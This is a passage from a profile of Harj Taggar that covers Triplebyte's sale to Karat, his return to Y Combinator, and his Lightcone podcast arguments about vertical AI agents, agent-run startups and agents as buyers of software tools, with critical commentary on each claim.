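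There is some reason for caution besides the second-hand quotation. Rachel joined the company's leadership after its early years, and Otherbranch sells a service modelled on early Triplebyte, so she has an interest in believing that the first version worked. But her account fits the reported numbers. Revenue of $1 million a month in 2019 is $12 million a year, which is slightly above the range in which she says the company could cover its costs, but only about a third of the $35 million it had just raised.

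Her explanation also makes it harder to blame the failure entirely on what happened after Taggar left. The subscription database, the public profiles, Screen and the final sale all came under Bartram. But Taggar was in charge when Triplebyte accepted the $35 million, and with it the expectation of very fast growth. His public statements don't show whether he had a sound plan for meeting that expectation or left because he had doubts about it.

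### The sale to Karat

On 16 March 2023, Karat (2023) announced that it was buying Triplebyte's assessment product, its library of questions and the team behind them. Karat is a Seattle company that conducts technical interviews for employers, and investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in 2021. It wanted a test that employers could give to large numbers of applicants before those interviews. Triplebyte's test adjusted its difficulty as each person answered, so each question could reveal more about their ability than a question on a fixed test.

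The companies did not disclose the price. Triplebyte appeared to have run out of funding, according to Kowatek's *Technical recruitment platform Karat snaps up Triplebyte to add AI-based quizzes*, a rough copy of a TechCrunch report. A company in that position has little bargaining power, so its investors probably lost most of their money.

Karat did not take over the part of the business that found jobs for engineers. Triplebyte closed its candidate network on 31 March, along with Magnet, its last recruiting product, which automatically messaged engineers on employers' behalf. Users had about two weeks to download their information before they lost access to their profiles and scores. Karat said in *Triplebyte Welcome*, a notice to former candidates, that it could not provide them. Four years earlier Taggar had described Triplebyte to VentureBeat as "the new credential for engineering skill",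 but engineers who had earned it could no longer show it to employers.

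## Return to Y Combinator and the Lightcone podcast

Ralston announced Taggar's return to YC as a partner on 7 April 2020, almost three years before Triplebyte closed in March 2023. YC's standard investment is now far larger than it was during his first period there. *Michael Seibel on his next ten years at YC* (Tan and Seibel, 2024) gives it as $500,000.

YC now gives the title of group partner to the former founders who choose and advise its startups. Tan (2023) wrote in *Meet YC's newest Group Partner and Visiting Group Partners* that they support their companies "for life". In March 2024 YC had 14 group partners, who were about to divide each batch into four groups and plan the programme separately for each. This extended Graham's 2013 "sharding". Visiting group partners do similar work but commit to one batch at a time. Taggar introduced nine new visiting partners in *Meet YC's Newest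 Visiting Partners*.

Taggar is now a managing partner, according to his YC profile, but YC does not seem to have announced the promotion. Tan and Seibel wrote that YC usually keeps changes to its internal structure private. Happenstance, a site that compiles professional profiles, dates the promotion to 2023, which is plausible but second-hand. He had the title by 3 December 2025, when the online talk show TBPN listed him as a managing partner.

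Y Combinator credits him with advising more than 1,000 companies over 17 batches, including five that have gone public and more than 20 that reached a $1 billion valuation. These numbers don't measure his own effect, because YC had picked the companies from a large pool of applicants and other partners advised them too. All seven successes that YC names, among them Coinbase, Instacart and GOAT, date from his first period there, so they aren't evidence about his work since 2020.

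It is also unclear what YC counts as advising. *Diana Hu Is YC's Newest Managing Partner* (Tan, 2026) reports that Taggar's colleague Diana Hu had worked with nearly 230 companies in 18 batches by June 2026, or about 13 a batch, compared with about 59 for Taggar. He probably didn't do four times as much advising. YC may be counting all 339 companies in the six batches from summer 2010 to winter 2013. His figure of 17 batches also looks out of date, since Hu first worked at YC a year after Taggar returned and already has more.

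### Lightcone

Lightcone, YC's podcast about startups and AI, began in 2024. Taggar hosts it with Hu, fellow managing partner Jared Friedman, and Tan, who is now YC's chief executive. In some episodes they discuss a subject among themselves, and in others they interview a guest, such as Aaron Levie, the head of the cloud storage company Box. Most episodes last between 25 minutes and an hour. Lightcone had reached its 26th numbered episode by May 2025.

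The hosts take many of their examples from startups they advise. This gives them information that outsiders lack, but YC owns shares in those startups and gains if customers and investors believe in them. Many listeners are also potential applicants, and one episode is interrupted by an advertisement for the next batch. When a host says a company is "getting great traction", usually without giving a figure, the claim is best treated as an investor's opinion.

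### Why agents might be bigger than SaaS

The hosts made their main argument about AI companies in Y Combinator's *Vertical AI Agents Could Be 10X Bigger Than SaaS* (2024). A vertical AI agent is an AI system that does a whole job in one industry, such as handling a dental clinic's insurance claims. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that people subscribe to and use over the internet. Virtualization Review's *The Future of AI Follow the Money* (2024) reported that Friedman opened the case for agents by comparing them with SaaS.

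By his account, SaaS took off after 2004, when browsers gained a function that let a web page fetch new data without reloading, so websites could behave like desktop programs. Over 20 years, more than 40% of venture capital went to SaaS companies, and over 300 of them reached a value of $1 billion, according to the transcript in Coconote's *Exploring the Future of Vertical AI Agents*.

Large technology companies won the obvious consumer products, such as email and online documents, but left most business software alone. Each kind of business software requires deep knowledge of a dull subject, and people at Google lacked the patience to learn payroll rules. That left room for Gusto, a payroll company.

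Friedman expected large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, to create a similar opportunity. For every billion-dollar SaaS company, he could imagine an AI company selling "the software plus the people in one product". YC's summary of the episode mentions "300 billion dollar companies", meaning 300 companies worth at least $1 billion each.

Hu then explained why the new companies might be larger than the old ones. A business that buys SaaS still needs employees to enter data and approve results, and it spends far more on wages than on software. A vendor whose agent does the employees' work can therefore compete for some of the wage budget too. If a company pays $100,000 a year for customer support software and $1 million to the people who use it, a SaaS vendor can compete only for the $100,000, but a vendor whose agent does the whole job can compete for $1.1 million. Friedman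 agreed that the new companies could be ten times as large.

The $1.1 million is the most the customer would pay, and the actual price could be far lower. If several vendors offer equally good agents, they will undercut each other and the customer will keep most of the savings. One host partly answered this objection by citing customer support, where a web search turned up about a hundred competitors. Nearly all sold simple products that made a good demonstration, and only three or four were attempting the complicated work of a real support team. That left room for new companies in 2024, but such an attractive market is likely to draw better competitors.

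The one-for-one comparison with SaaS also assumes that existing SaaS companies will not build the agents themselves. These companies already have the customers and know the dull subjects, the advantage that protected them from Google.

### Taggar's part in the argument

The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but Taggar's contributions are easy to pick out because they are mostly about Triplebyte. He recalled that instead of a marketing executive, he had hired Mike, an engineer from MIT who had learned online advertising to sell a smart frying pan. Triplebyte had about 50 staff, but its advertising, which included taking over a railway station, made people think it had hundreds. Taggar concluded that a good engineer can do the work of many people in an ordinary department, and that LLMs would extend this much further.

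He also mentioned that Triplebyte had at one point spent about a million dollars a month on marketing, slightly less than its revenue in April 2019. If the two figures are from the same period, the advertising cost almost as much as the company earned, though Mike may have saved it from needing a marketing department.

In his more useful example, Triplebyte needed both a client's engineers and its recruiters to agree to a purchase, but the recruiters opposed a product that threatened their jobs. Triplebyte could not fully replace the recruiters, so it had to keep working with them. Taggar thought an AI company could avoid this problem by doing all of the recruiting, because a young client would never need to build a large recruiting team. He pointed to Apriora, a YC company whose software conducts both the recruiter's first interview and the technical interview.

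A host who was probably Taggar made the same point about software testing. Rainforest QA, an older YC company, had to sell its product to heads of engineering as a way to employ fewer testers, while also persuading the testers to use it. Momentic, a newer YC company, could tell engineers they needed no testers at all.

This is a good explanation of why replacing a whole team can be easier to sell than helping it, but the explanation applies only if the agent can do the whole job. A company whose agent handles 80% of the work still needs the remaining employees to cooperate, so it has the same difficulty as Triplebyte.

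Taggar remembered the winter 2023 batch as the first with LLM products, which he said did little more than produce imperfect text. Newer models made most of them obsolete. By November 2024, he thought that agents were about to replace whole teams and that voice systems, which had been too slow and unrealistic about six months earlier, were now usable for real telephone calls.

The hosts also discussed a counterexample, Rippling, which sells many kinds of HR and IT software together. A co-host said Taggar would know about it because he had interviewed its founder, Parker Conrad. Someone, evidently Taggar, replied that Rippling is "essentially the case against Vertical". Conrad was trying to combine many specialised products on one platform, and if he succeeds, there will be fewer separate billion-dollar companies than Friedman predicted.

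### Triplebyte's old problem

In Lightcone's *Startups Ideas You Can Now Build With AI* (May 2025), Tan asked Taggar which startup ideas AI had made workable, and Taggar named recruiting. Triplebyte had to connect companies, engineers looking for jobs, and other engineers whom it paid to interview the job seekers. It needed thousands of interviews to build labelled data, meaning records of candidates' answers with judgments of how good they were. It didn't have enough to train machine-learning models until its third or fourth year.

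From its first day, Mercor, a newer hiring marketplace, could use LLMs to evaluate people. It also expanded from engineers to analysts and other workers, which Taggar said would have taken Triplebyte years because each profession required a new set of data.

An LLM can remove much of the cost of evaluating candidates, but that doesn't show that its evaluations are right. Triplebyte's founders had checked their test mainly against their own interviews, and had much less evidence of how people performed once hired. A company that uses an LLM on its first day has no evidence of its own about how its candidates perform once hired, and has to wait for them to start work to get it. Taggar gave no figures on how well Mercor's scores predict job performance.

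Taggar acknowledged that the earlier companies had done badly. Triplebyte's main competitor, Hired, had raised over $100 million, about twice as much as Triplebyte, but he said the category "did not do particularly well". He admired Mercor's founders for persisting with investors who had already lost money on similar ideas.

Later in the episode he described Triplebyte as effectively a recruiting agency, with its own recruiters who matched candidates to companies and helped them negotiate pay. He said it reached annual revenue of $20 million to $24 million, based on its best months. That is about twice the rate reported in April 2019, so either revenue grew quickly afterwards or he remembered it as higher than it was. The company's growth was very fast for an agency but unimpressive compared with the best software companies, and it became harder to sustain because more business required more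 staff.

The result was a low gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of the service. Taggar thought it was just as harmful that managers spent their time organising interviewers and recruiters when the "existential issue" was how to get millions of engineers onto the platform. His account fits what Rachel, Triplebyte's later head of product, wrote about its failure, and suggests that the problem began before subscriptions replaced placement fees. Cheaper interviews would have helped Triplebyte's margins without bringing in the engineers it was missing.

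Taggar wrote the entry on personal AI tutors in one of YC's "requests for startups", the lists it publishes of ideas it wants to fund. He said that personalised teaching for everyone was a long-standing promise of the internet, and that LLMs had finally made it possible.

He also recalled that YC had been wrong to dismiss startups selling tools for running machine-learning systems. When he returned in 2020, the partners were not interested in them because such startups "never go anywhere". Friedman had once counted the applications and found more companies selling these tools than companies that might buy them. Founders who kept going for a few years ended up well positioned, including those of Replicate, who had stopped work for several months during the pandemic.

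Taggar concluded from this that people should follow their own curiosity. This resembles his earlier remedy for "second-time founder syndrome", which was to work on a problem the founder wants solved. Curiosity may well have kept these founders going, but the story leaves out people who were equally curious about technologies that never worked.

### From selling tools to running the business

By YC's Demo Day on 3 December 2025, Taggar saw some startups in the new batch using AI agents to run whole businesses themselves. He told TBPN that about a year earlier many startups had been building infrastructure for agents, and that others had then sold agents to companies in particular industries. In the new batch, Fernstone was an insurance broker and Sava set up and administered trusts, so both competed with the kind of company to which they might have sold software.

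Taggar recognised this as a return to the "full-stack startup" of the 2010s, which did everything itself. Some food companies of that period cooked meals in vans around San Francisco, while DoorDash only delivered other people's food. DoorDash's approach scaled better because every new customer of a full-stack company meant more work for its staff. Taggar hoped it would be different this time because a company could improve its agents and would not "need to hire, like, a thousand people to do the work", and he thought this seemed to be working.

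He reported that startups were signing larger contracts within months of starting than YC had ever seen, and he credited AI. Their revenue no longer rose steadily; it might be flat for a month and then jump when a large customer signed. A few such contracts make a company look very good on Demo Day, but they also make its growth rate a poor guide to the following year.

Taggar thought startups could now sell to large companies much earlier because the engineers there "don't even believe in AI" and so could not build competing products. That claim about engineers is too sweeping, and later in the interview he said that Google's best engineers probably wanted to work on Gemini, its AI model. His better explanation was that he expected OpenAI and similar companies to pursue exciting consumer products, and thought their best people would not want to spend years on auditing or insurance.

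His central claim was that agents will let these businesses grow without hiring in proportion, but he gave no figures on staff or costs for Fernstone or Sava. Even if their agents prepare documents several times faster, the number of completed cases could grow much less, because people may still have to check the work and clients still have to sign up. Taggar's experience at Triplebyte is a reason for caution, since doing the work was only part of building that business. Fernstone and Sava would have to show that they can both win and serve customers cheaply.

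### Agents as customers

In February 2026 the hosts discussed what happens when AI agents do the buying. People had begun to run several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at once and let them make most of the decisions. Taggar pointed out in Y Combinator's *The AI Agent Economy Is Here* (2026) that these decisions included which tools to use. He said the leading products had been little more than advanced autocomplete a year earlier.

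His main example was Supabase, a YC company that hosts databases. The number of new databases had risen sharply as people built software with AI, and agents often chose Supabase by default. Taggar attributed this to its documentation, which he called the best available. He expected Mintlify, another YC company, to benefit because it helps software companies write documentation that agents can use. He argued that if agents make vastly more choices than people did, even a 5% improvement in documentation could increase sales enormously.

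Hu had firmer evidence that this matters. The founder of Resend, a YC-funded email service, had found that ChatGPT was one of its top three sources of new customers. Some of those customers were presumably people following a chatbot's recommendation, so the figure does not cover only choices that agents made alone.

Taggar thought it reasonable for an agent to assume that the tool with the best documentation was the best tool. Tan soon gave a counterexample. Claude Code had chosen an old model, Whisper, to transcribe his videos, and it took an hour to process an hour of video. Tan then found that another service, Groq, was 200 times faster and cost a tenth as much. Hu attributed Claude Code's choice to Groq's documentation being harder for an agent to read. A company with a worse product can therefore gain customers by writing better documentation, at least until agents begin to test the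 alternatives. The rise in new databases is weak evidence of lasting demand, because many of them may belong to projects that nobody ends up using.

Taggar expected agents to make choices outside programming too. Someone might first ask an agent to book a particular restaurant, and later trust it to pick the restaurant. He also speculated, repeating Paul Buchheit's idea, that agents might one day trade with each other in their own money, and said it was unclear what human money would then be worth. Taggar does not appear to have said anything substantial in public about AI safety or regulation.

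His more modest practical advice to founders was to use agents enough to know what they can do, which tools they work well with and where they get stuck, and then to design their own products so that agents could use them without trouble.
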